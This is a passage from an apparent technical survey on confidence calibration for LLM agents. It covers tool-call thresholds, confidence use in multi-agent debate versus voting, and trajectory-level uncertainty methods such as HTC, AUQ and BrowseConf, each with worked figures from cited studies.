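Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues rewarded agents for right answers and for confidence that matched the outcome. The obvious reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. But at zero confidence, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so an unsure agent gains little by finding the right answer. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22.3%. A revised reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. With it, the agent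 got 45.5% right, its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

### Why one threshold isn't enough

UALA applied the same threshold before and after the tool call. Han and colleagues say they did this to save cost, and they acknowledge that a threshold set on answers produced without tools may not suit later steps.

One reason to use different thresholds is that the alternatives to answering change. With the penalties used earlier, the threshold was 0.8 for answering instead of calling a tool and 0.7 for answering instead of declining. An agent with a confidence of 0.75 should call the tool. If its confidence is still 0.75 after the call and it has no other tool to try, it should answer. An agent that used 0.8 for both decisions would decline questions it should answer.

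Searching also changes how a confidence score should be interpreted. Xuan and colleagues' trained search agent averaged 0.948 confidence on wrong answers to Natural Questions, compared with 0.879 on the same questions without search. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject a typical wrong answer before a search but accept it afterwards. By contrast, a correction fitted before any reading held back right answers in Chhikara's replay. Developers therefore need answers marked right or wrong from both before and after retrieval, and Chhikara suggests fitting the calibration separately for each depth of retrieval.

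The first threshold can use a signal other than confidence in an answer. Sun and colleagues' probe, for example, predicts whether the model will fail without the tool before the model answers. This prediction can't replace a check on the final answer, because it doesn't reflect what the tool returned.

### Allowing for unreliable tools

A gate designed as if every tool result were correct will call tools too often. In Chhikara's records, averaged over the three models, an extra batch of passages turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time. It also turned a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time, an error that skipping the extra retrieval would have avoided.

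For GPT-OSS-120B, combining these records with its accuracy at each stage implies that a batch corrected about 42% of wrong answers and spoiled about 5.6% of right ones. If those rates were the same at every level of confidence c, the expected gain from another batch would be

0.42 × (1 − c) − 0.056 × c

Reading more would lower accuracy when confidence is above about 0.88. If reading a batch is a tenth as bad as giving a wrong answer, the agent should stop once its confidence reaches about 0.67. The true rates probably vary with confidence, and we can't tell how from Chhikara's averages.

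Tool quality can matter more than anything about the model. The 3-billion-parameter search agent got 34.8% of a set of short factual questions right when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 76.2% when it used a live web search service. A confidence threshold tuned for one of these tools would be badly wrong for the other. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a search, the agent should search the old copy only when its confidence is below about 0.25, and use the live service when its confidence is below about 0.66.

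Lin and colleagues point out that a model can't estimate this reliability by introspection, because noise in tools and their surroundings is external to the model. The model's confidence after a search is a poor substitute, because searching can raise confidence in wrong answers. The developer has to measure accuracy with each tool on marked questions, as Ding and colleagues did for p₁, and measure it again when the tool changes.

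Even a tool's measured average reliability doesn't show when an individual call fails. Zhang and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as asking the user to clarify, for when a tool returns something unexpected.

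## Confidence in debates between models

An agent that doubts its answer can also consult other models. In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each model answers independently and gives its reasoning.
2. Each model reads the others' answers and reasoning, then answers again.
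3. The models repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A vote over the last answers, or a separate judge model, decides the result.

The debaters may be different models or copies of the same one. Suppose one takes into account that Utzon's birthday was in April and answers 55, while two others overlook the month and answer 54. In the next round, the argument about April can lead the two to correct their answers. But the first can also switch from the right answer to 54 because it is outnumbered.

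### Whether to debate at all

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, measured how often each of these happens. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question alone and then through a debate between two opposing debaters and a judge:

| Benchmark | Debate corrected the answer | Debate spoiled the answer | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 11.9% | 6.6% | 70.0% | 11.5% |
| GSM8K | 19.1% | 14.0% | 57.3% | 9.6% |
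| MMLU | 6.9% | 4.2% | 82.6% | 6.3% |

Debate used four to six times as many tokens on these benchmarks, and on most questions it did not change whether the answer was right. The break-even formula for interrupting an agent applies here too. If debate corrects a share r of wrong answers and makes a share d of right ones wrong, it raises accuracy when confidence in the first answer is below r/(r + d). On GSM8K, r is 67% and d is 20%, so debate helps below a confidence of about 0.77. On MedQA, the threshold is 0.86. These thresholds hold only if r and d are the same at every confidence level, and they are lower once the extra tokens are taken into account.

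Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, put a confidence threshold before the debate. Their method, DOWN, averages the token probabilities of one model's response and returns its answer if the average is above a threshold of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Otherwise two more agents answer, and all three revise after reading the other two answers with their confidence scores. A full debate takes six model calls. These are the results on 756 questions from MUSR, a set of reasoning problems about short stories, with a vote deciding each debate:

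| Model | One answer | Always debate | DOWN | Calls per question, DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 1.28 |

DOWN matched or beat constant debate with far fewer calls, but debate can't explain all of its advantage over a single answer. Each debate adds five calls, so Llama-3.3 70B, which averaged 1.02 calls per question, debated only about three of the 756 questions. Yet its accuracy was 1.5 points higher with DOWN than with a single answer, a gain of about 11 questions. A more likely cause is a difference between the prompts used for DOWN and for the single answer.

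Fan and colleagues' own method, iMAD, replaces the threshold with a small classifier. The model gives an answer with its reasoning, then has to argue against that answer, and finally states its confidence in both positions. The classifier reads 41 features of this text, including the stated confidences, hedging words such as "maybe", contrast words such as "however", and measures of readability. It was enough to train it on two datasets that weren't among the test benchmarks. These are the averages over six benchmarks, three of which include images:

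| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 81.1% | 1,324 |
| Vote over five answers | 82.2% | 7,626 |
| Always debate | 84.7% | 5,701 |
| DOWN, threshold 0.8 | 82.3% | 1,833 |
| iMAD | 86.4% | 2,053 |

The paper's headline figures, up to 92% fewer tokens and up to 13.5 points more accuracy, come from different comparisons. The first is relative to GroupDebate, a token-heavy method with five agents, and the second is relative to a single answer on GSM8K. iMAD beat constant debate on GSM8K mainly by avoiding debates that would have made right answers wrong. It debated 22% of the questions. Skipping debate on the rest missed corrections on 2.9% of all questions but kept right answers from being changed to wrong ones on 11.3%.

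The training labels record only whether the first answer was right, so they give the classifier no direct information about which errors a debate would fix. The token counts are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. With GPT-5 nano on MedQA, a debate used 46,352 tokens on average, and iMAD used 562 more tokens per question than a single answer. Those extra tokens are enough for average-length debates on about 1.2% of questions, yet accuracy rose by 3.9 points. Either iMAD's debates were much shorter than average, or part of the gain came from something else, such as the self-criticism.

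### Weighing the answers

When debaters still disagree at the end, a vote can give more weight to the confident ones. Suppose Utzon was either 54 or 55, and both ages are equally likely at the start. One agent answers 55 with 90% confidence, and two answer 54 with 60% each. If the agents make independent errors and their confidence is calibrated, the right weight for each vote is its log-odds:

weight = ln(c / (1 − c))

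The vote for 55 has a weight of 2.20. The two votes for 54 have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so 55 wins, with an 80% chance of being right. A simple majority vote would have chosen 54, and so would adding up the confidences, which gives 1.2 for 54 and 0.9 for 55.

But if the first agent is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%, its vote should also weigh 0.41. Then 54 should win, with a 60% chance of being right. The lone agent's answer should win only if that agent's true accuracy is above 69%. Weighting votes by log-odds makes overconfidence especially harmful, because one vote at 99% outweighs eleven votes at 60%.

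ReConcile, a debate system by Chen, Saha and Bansal, weights each model's vote by its stated confidence, after correcting the confidence scores. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) criticise ReConcile for using a fixed correction that overlooks differences in reliability between models. In their system, ConfMAD, two different models answer and then take turns for two rounds, reading each other's arguments and confidence scores. If they still disagree, the system chooses the answer with the higher confidence score. ConfMAD learns how to correct the scores from separate questions with known answers.

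Lin and Hooi tested GPT-4o-mini with two partners, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, on four benchmarks. The last column is the average over the eight combinations, and the calibrated versions use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed accuracy:

| Confidence shown to the debaters | MMLU, with Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.7% |
| Probability of the answer, raw | 80.1% | 74.4% |
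| Probability of the answer, calibrated | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Stated confidence, raw | 82.9% | 75.1% |
| Stated confidence, calibrated | 83.4% | 76.3% |

On this MMLU pairing, showing raw probabilities was no better than showing no confidence, while showing calibrated ones added three points. Calibration matters more in a debate than for one model deciding alone, because correcting two models separately can change which of them is more confident, whereas correcting one model's scores usually leaves their order unchanged. If one model is right 70% of the time when it reports 95%, and the other is right 80% of the time when it reports 85%, the correction reverses the outcome of the vote.

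The gain came from more than breaking ties. With calibrated probabilities on MMLU, the final answers of GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 were each two to three points more accurate than after a debate without confidence. The five baselines leave out the alternative that takes the least computation, which is to return whichever initial answer has the higher calibrated confidence. Debate with a weaker partner can also lower accuracy. On the arithmetic problems of BIGGSM, Phi-4 alone got 76.0% right, more than any version of its debate with GPT-4o-mini.

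### One confidence for the whole debate

A controller that has to decide what to do after a debate needs a confidence estimate for the final answer, and the confidence of the winning debater ignores the other one. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested ways to combine the two. If two agents agree and make independent errors, the combined confidence on a two-answer question is

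c = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Two agents at 0.8 then give 0.94. If they disagree, the log-odds are subtracted instead of added, so two equally confident agents give 0.5.

Agents that have read each other's arguments don't make independent errors, so Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds by a discount, which they fit on questions with known answers. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. With the median discount, two agents that each give an answer 0.8 confidence have a combined confidence of 0.86 instead of 0.94. For their main method, the discount reduced the calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with one confidence signal and from 0.112 to 0.063 with another.

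The method also has a gate that can undo the effect of the debate. Each agent keeps its revised answer only if its confidence, measured in log-odds, rose by more than a fitted amount, and otherwise returns to its first answer. If the required rise is 0.5, for example, going from 60% to 70% isn't enough to keep the new answer, but going from 60% to 75% is.

Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of open-weight models, six on each of five tasks. This table shows the change in weighted F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the answer categories, compared with the better single model. The methods that use confidence took it from token probabilities:

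| Method | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| ConfMAD | −5.1 | −6.1 | −7.9 | −3.4 | +4.1 |
| Gate and combined confidence | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.9 |

ConfMAD still gained accuracy on MMLU but lost it on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), on judging a writer's stance (VAST and EZStance) and on detecting hate speech (HatEval). The gate mostly prevented those losses but did not make the pair much more accurate than the better of the two models.

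The larger benefit was in ranking answers by confidence. Elahi and colleagues dropped the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest. On this measure, their method scored a median of 2.4 points higher than debating only after a disagreement when using token probabilities, and 2.2 points higher when using stated confidence. Combining the initial answers without a debate did significantly worse, as did using the gate alone, so the debate added some useful information about which answers to trust.

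### Discussion compared with voting

A debate that ends in a vote combines two things that could help, and voting needs no discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that voting provides most of the gain. In their theory, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose it holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. Reading another agent's answer adds one ball for that answer. If the other agent is also right 60% of the time, the expected share of right balls afterwards is

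0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is the same as before. In general, if pₜ is the agent's chance of giving the right answer after round t, then

E[pₜ | everything before round t] = pₜ₋₁

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. One debate may move an agent towards the truth and another away from it, but the average change is zero. The result requires that the peers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. An agent reading better-informed peers would improve on average.

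Voting can raise accuracy even if no agent changes its answer, just as voting over repeated samples from one model does when each sample is more likely to be right than wrong.

The theory leaves out the content of the arguments. Every answer adds one ball, whether the reasoning behind it is sound or nonsense, so the theorem applies to debaters that count answers and doesn't rule out learning from a good argument. Choi and colleagues' experiments are therefore needed to show how real models behave. They used five copies of a model, each of which read all the others' answers, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

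| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion was best for both models. The result for Qwen depends heavily on one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by 2.5 points without the arithmetic benchmark. The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the theory predicts. The vote probably got worse with debate because agents that had read the same answers came to make the same errors.

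Debate did better when the agents had different roles. With agents playing a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine questions, and voting scored 82.4%. The same approach did worse than voting on GSM8K, where the best debate scored 89.0% and voting scored 93.7%.

Fan and colleagues found that constant debate beat a vote over five answers by 2.5 points on average, but their comparison may understate the benefit of voting. They report a default temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most probable token almost every time. If they used that setting for the vote too, the five answers would have been nearly identical, and voting couldn't have helped much. Eo and colleagues also report a temperature of zero, so their comparison with voting has the same problem.

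### What confidence adds to the theory

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change one part of the urn model. A ball's size now depends on the confidence of the agent that gave the answer. Suppose the other agent reports 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Starting again from three right balls and two wrong ones, the expected share of right balls becomes

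0.6 × 3.9/5.9 + 0.4 × 3/5.5 = 0.615

The belief now tends to rise with each round, which makes it a submartingale. Zhu and colleagues assume that the agents are identical, that they all read one another, and that confidence is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

The last assumption isn't quite strong enough. The proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, and this can fail when confidence varies a lot. Suppose the other agent reports 1 or 0.02 with equal chance when it is right, and always 0.5 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is slightly higher on right answers, 0.51 against 0.50, but the expected belief falls from 60% to 59.9%. The effect is tiny here, and it disappears under the stronger assumption that right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given confidence level.

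Real models also have to use each other's confidence sensibly, which the theory takes for granted. Zhu and colleagues trained them to do so with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and well-calibrated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. During training, the agents began to ignore one another and write only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". They also sampled ten initial answers and started some of the debates from the five with the most variety. These are averages over the eight reported scores, two of which are for subjects within MMLU:

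| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Vote over five answers | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Varied start, trained without confidence | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 75.1% | 70.6% |

The comparison with voting is biased towards debate, because the voters had no extra training and only five samples. The last two rows are a fairer test of confidence, which added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. No row shows a vote among trained models without discussion, so we can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the training.

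One debate in the paper does show discussion leading an agent to a correct answer that a vote would have rejected. The agents had to name the Moon's phase when it sets at noon, which is the third quarter. Two agents answered waning crescent, two answered full moon, and one correctly answered third quarter. That agent's confidence was 2 out of 10, so neither a majority nor a confidence-weighted vote would have chosen its answer. After reading all the arguments, one of the agents that had answered full moon switched to third quarter and raised its confidence from 3 to 8. However, its new reasoning was still muddled, and it called the full moon a possibility.

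### Confidence that rises during the debate

Confidence may become less informative as a debate goes on. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chances of winning. Since one side wins and the other loses, the average should be 50%, but it was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last. By the end, both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

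Differences in skill don't explain this. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when they were told in the prompt that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

These numbers measure confidence in winning an argument from an assigned side, not confidence in a factual answer. They also don't contradict the assumption behind the submartingale result, because right answers could still have higher confidence than wrong ones even if every agent's confidence rose by ten points.

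Lin and Hooi's data provide a more direct test of that assumption. They looked at MMLU questions on which GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 gave different answers with different confidence and one of them was right. With raw probabilities, the right model was the more confident one in 61% of cases before the debate but only 27% after one round, when choosing the less confident model would have been much better. With calibrated probabilities, the figures were 67% before and 57% after. The 27% figure comes from only 99 cases, and the disagreements that survive a round are probably the hardest ones. Still, confidence can shift from favouring the right answer to favouring the wrong one after a single round, and in the urn model that would make further discussion harmful.

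### When to end the debate

None of these systems uses a confidence threshold to end a debate early. ConfMAD and DOWN run a fixed number of rounds, and Lin and Hooi leave a dynamic stopping rule to future work. In iMAD, a judge model reads the arguments after each round and ends the debate if one side is clearly better.

If discussion doesn't change an agent's expected accuracy, another round uses more compute with no expected benefit, so the best number of rounds is zero. Choi and colleagues' results suggest a similar default for small, identical models, because voting immediately beat debating, and two rounds of debate beat three or five. A longer debate is justified only if there is evidence that the agents know different things or can recognise a better argument.

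Ending a debate once every agent is confident enough would often end it too early, because confidence rises during the debate. With a threshold of 75%, this rule would have counted 61.7% of Prasad and Nguyen's debates as settled while the two sides still held opposite positions. Requiring agreement as well would prevent this, but agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between independent answers, as the discount of 0.65 indicates. The threshold would also need to be calibrated separately for each round.

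The gate that Elahi and colleagues use lets the agents debate once and then keeps or rejects the result, so it doesn't need to predict whether another round will help. This doesn't save tokens, so it suits cases where letting a debate turn a correct answer into a wrong one is worse than using the extra tokens. To save tokens as well, a developer can measure accuracy after zero, one and two rounds on questions with known answers, and use the smallest number of rounds beyond which accuracy stops rising.

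## Continuing, replanning or restarting a long task

An agent on a research or programming task may take dozens of steps before it has an answer. If its confidence drops partway through, it can continue with the same plan, keep its work but change the plan, or discard its work and start again. To choose well, the controller needs an estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed, but most confidence signals describe a single answer or action.

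### Why step confidences can't be multiplied

Multiplying the step confidences correctly estimates the chance that the whole task succeeds only if the steps succeed or fail independently. For twenty steps at 95% each, the product is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

Multiplying the confidence in each step can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task that depends on one fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 1/4. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. An agent comes close to the first case when both steps rely on the same web page, and to the second when its budget covers only one step.

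For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The step confidences contain no information about ρ.

Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the chance that the whole task succeeds if each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. An agent's confidence at step 12 usually isn't that probability, because the agent may not know that step 3 went wrong.

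Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a planning program can calculate how many actions are still needed to reach the goal. They counted a step as right if it didn't increase that number. Because the steps were dependent, multiplying their average success rates gave too low an estimate of the chance of making no wrong steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product was 49% over 20 steps, while the actual chance was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

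Overconfidence has the opposite effect. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer four separate questions in a row, its calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 on single answers to 0.36–0.53 on the whole chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence affected the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

The product also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent can sometimes repair the damage. Among Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through, and the agent's average confidence in that action was 86%. The agent got back to where it had been in 60% of these runs, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the damage, which count towards the 50-step limit.

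### One confidence for the whole run

Averaging a signal over the run avoids the problem with multiplication but often predicts failure poorly. Oh and colleagues tested averages of token log-probability, entropy and stated confidence on τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 in two domains. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) also found that confidence in the generated text isn't enough to identify failures in long tasks, and instead models how uncertainty spreads between related steps.

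SAUP, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives more weight to steps that matter more. If u_t is the uncertainty at step t and w_t its weight, the score for the run is

U = Σ w_t u_t

Suppose a booking agent searches for flights, picks a fare and pays, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. An uncertainty of 0.5 at the payment and 0.1 elsewhere gives a score of 0.34. If the 0.5 is instead at the search, which the agent can easily repeat, the score is 0.18. A plain average is 0.23 in both cases. *SAUP* (2024) acknowledges that the learned version of the weights needs hand-labelled examples, which are expensive and may not carry over to complex situations. The method also relies on accurate step uncertainties.

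UProp, by Duan and colleagues, tries to separate the uncertainty of the current decision from what it inherits from earlier ones. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method adds up one term per step:

I(θ; a₁, …, a_T | s₀) = Σ I(θ; a_t | h_{t−1})

θ stands for what the model is unsure about, a_t is the action at step t, and h_{t−1} is the history before it. Each term measures how much knowing θ would help to predict that action. UProp estimates the terms by sampling alternative paths and comparing their actions. If half of the sampled paths for the opera house question look up Utzon and half look up Peter Hall, and the model is certain of every later step, all of the uncertainty comes from the first search. Averaging over the run would dilute it. But sampling multiplies the computation the task requires, and an agent can't safely try several versions of a step that sends an email.

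Holistic Trajectory Calibration, or HTC, instead learns from finished runs which patterns of confidence go with success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the token log-probabilities of the whole run. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the run's length and structure. A logistic model, the same kind of formula as the simplest hidden-state probe, turns them into a probability of success. The version in this table drops the less useful features:

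| Signal | SimpleQA: AUROC, ECE | GPQA: AUROC, ECE | HLE: AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655, 0.121 | 0.593, 0.454 | 0.614, 0.656 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.699, 0.101 | 0.614, 0.424 | 0.604, 0.686 |
| Token probabilities, all steps | 0.692, 0.110 | 0.649, 0.414 | 0.551, 0.685 |
| HTC | 0.752, 0.068 | 0.706, 0.102 | 0.644, 0.031 |

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) of very hard expert questions. HTC improved the ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA, but it had the advantage of training on labelled runs, unlike the other three signals. Its HLE result is probably the least useful, although it looks the most impressive. The calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031 but the AUROC barely rose, so HTC seems mainly to have learned that agents usually fail this exam.

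If an agent's last message only submits the work, the message's token probabilities show that the agent is ready to finish, not that its solution is right. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) leaves out such messages when it uses HTC as a baseline.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu evaluated HTC on complete runs, where its score could help decide whether to accept the result or start again. A controller needs a score before the run ends to decide whether to replan, and they suggest that the same features could work on unfinished runs.

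### Reflecting partway through

Agentic Uncertainty Quantification, or AUQ, acts on stated confidence while the task is still going. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a controller that works like this at each step:

1. The model proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts.
2. If confidence is at or above a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent takes the action. The confidence and the explanation stay in its memory, where they can make later steps more cautious.
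3. If confidence is below the threshold, the controller sets the proposal aside. It asks the model to address the doubts it named, and samples three new proposals.
4. Each distinct action gets a score, which is the sum of the confidences of the samples that chose it, divided by three. The highest score wins.
5. If the winning score is still below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its most recent steps, the controller loads the full history and repeats the reflection.
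6. The agent takes the winning action and records its new confidence.

Suppose two of three samples suggest opening a drawer, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third suggests checking a shelf, with a confidence of 0.95. The drawer scores 0.50 and the shelf 0.32, so the agent opens the drawer. When the three samples disagree, no action can score more than 0.67, which is below a threshold of 0.8.

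Zhang, Choubey and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent (ReAct) | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Several samples and a vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| AUQ, doubts kept in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| AUQ, both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

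Most of the gain came from reflection. Voting accounts for more than half of AUQ's improvement over the ordinary agent on both benchmarks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from sampling again, whether or not the model addresses its uncertainty.

On ALFWorld, AUQ rescued about 39% of the ordinary agent's failures and disrupted about 6% of its successes. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues give these rates as 14.3% and 3.6%, but their figures must be shares of all tasks, because the difference between them is exactly AUQ's 10.7-point gain in success rate. By the break-even formula for interrupting an agent, AUQ helps whenever the agent fails more than about 13% of the time, compared with 82% for the critic of Vasudev and colleagues.

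Reflection can also make the agent more confident in a bad plan. Confidence rose more during reflection in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded. Successful runs often started with high confidence, which left little room for it to rise, but the controller still has a problem because an agent won't reflect again once its confidence in a bad plan passes the threshold. A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance between success and number of calls in these tests. At 0.95, the agent made many more calls to recheck trivial steps, with little extra success.

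### Restarting after a doubtful finish

BrowseConf leaves the agent alone until it has an answer. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, designed it for agents that look for obscure facts on the web:

1. The agent researches the question and gives an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. If confidence reaches the threshold, the controller returns the answer.
3. Otherwise the agent starts the task again, up to a limit of ten attempts.
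4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the controller returns the answer with the highest confidence.

In the basic version, called Zero, the agent starts each attempt with no information from the others. In the Summary version, it gets a summary of what the last attempt found and where it got stuck. In the Neg version, it gets a list of the earlier low-confidence answers and an instruction to find a different one.

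The confidence values are far too high but rank answers well. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, answers with a confidence of 90 to 94 were right at most 53% of the time. Answers below 70 were almost never right, and those above 95 were right more than twice as often as the average answer. Ou and colleagues therefore choose the threshold by measured accuracy instead of treating it as a probability. They use the lowest threshold above which answers to a separate set of questions are at least k% more accurate than average. If the agent gets 40% of those questions right and k is 20, answers above the threshold must be right at least 48% of the time, so the agent may still return many wrong answers.

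These are the accuracies on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts per question:

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B, English | GPT-OSS-120B, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8%, 1 | 38.0%, 1 | 29.5%, 1 | 51.1%, 1 |
| Vote over ten attempts | 47.5%, 10 | 50.5%, 10 | 36.7%, 10 | 59.9%, 10 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2%, 10 | 53.3%, 10 | 38.7%, 10 | 59.9%, 10 |
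| BrowseConf-Zero | 52.1%, 3.76 | 51.6%, 2.32 | 41.3%, 5.67 | 59.2%, 3.43 |
| BrowseConf-Summary | 48.7%, 3.31 | 49.2%, 2.06 | 40.1%, 5.55 | 53.4%, 3.74 |
| BrowseConf-Neg | 54.5%, 3.87 | 54.0%, 2.43 | 41.8%, 5.72 | 54.3%, 3.68 |

BrowseConf-Zero was about as accurate as the weighted vote over ten attempts, but used only a quarter to a little over half as many attempts. A weighted vote over four or five attempts would have been a fairer comparison, since the winning answer often stops changing before the tenth.

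Passing on information from the last attempt didn't reliably help. Neg did best in three of the four columns, but for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions it was five points worse than starting over. DeepSeek-V3.1 got half of those questions right at the first attempt, so some of the answers it was told to avoid under Neg were probably correct.

Whether to restart depends on the same quantities as whether to call a tool. With GPT-OSS-120B on the English questions, Neg used 2.87 extra attempts per question and raised accuracy by 20.7 points, which is one more right answer for every 14 extra attempts. With DeepSeek-V3.1, each additional right answer took 38 extra attempts. Restarting is therefore worthwhile with GPT-OSS-120B if avoiding a wrong answer is worth at least 14 extra attempts, and with DeepSeek-V3.1 only if it is worth at least 38.

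### When confidence starts to predict the outcome

Reflecting partway through a task makes sense only if confidence at that point indicates how the task will end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* with five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The tasks were 200 BrowseComp questions, all 289 questions from the Chinese version of BrowseComp, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could make up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and attempted every question eight times.

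The researchers recorded stated confidence and four signals based on token probabilities at every step, then measured how well each signal separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. At the end of the run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and after 90% of the run none had reached 0.70.

Summarising the earlier confidence values barely helped, with the lowest value so far raising the AUROC at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point. At the end of a run, the last value was better than the average. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues found the same with an ordinary agent in ALFWorld, where the last value had an AUROC of 0.913 and the average 0.783. Averaging over the run may therefore explain part of the weak result on τ²-bench.

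Confidence at the halfway point was also much too high, averaging 77% when only 31% of the runs would succeed. By the end it had fallen to 65%, and the calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. This table shows what happens if a controller flags every run whose confidence is below a threshold, when 62% of runs fail on average:

| Threshold and time | Failures flagged | Flagged runs that fail |
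|---|---|---|
| 80%, halfway | 62% | 68% |
| 90%, halfway | 96% | 64% |
| 80%, at the end | 46% | 95% |
| 90%, at the end | 76% | 88% |

With the 90% threshold, a controller would flag about 93 of every 100 runs at the halfway point, which is little better than interrupting all of them. At the end, it would flag about 54, of which 47 had failed.

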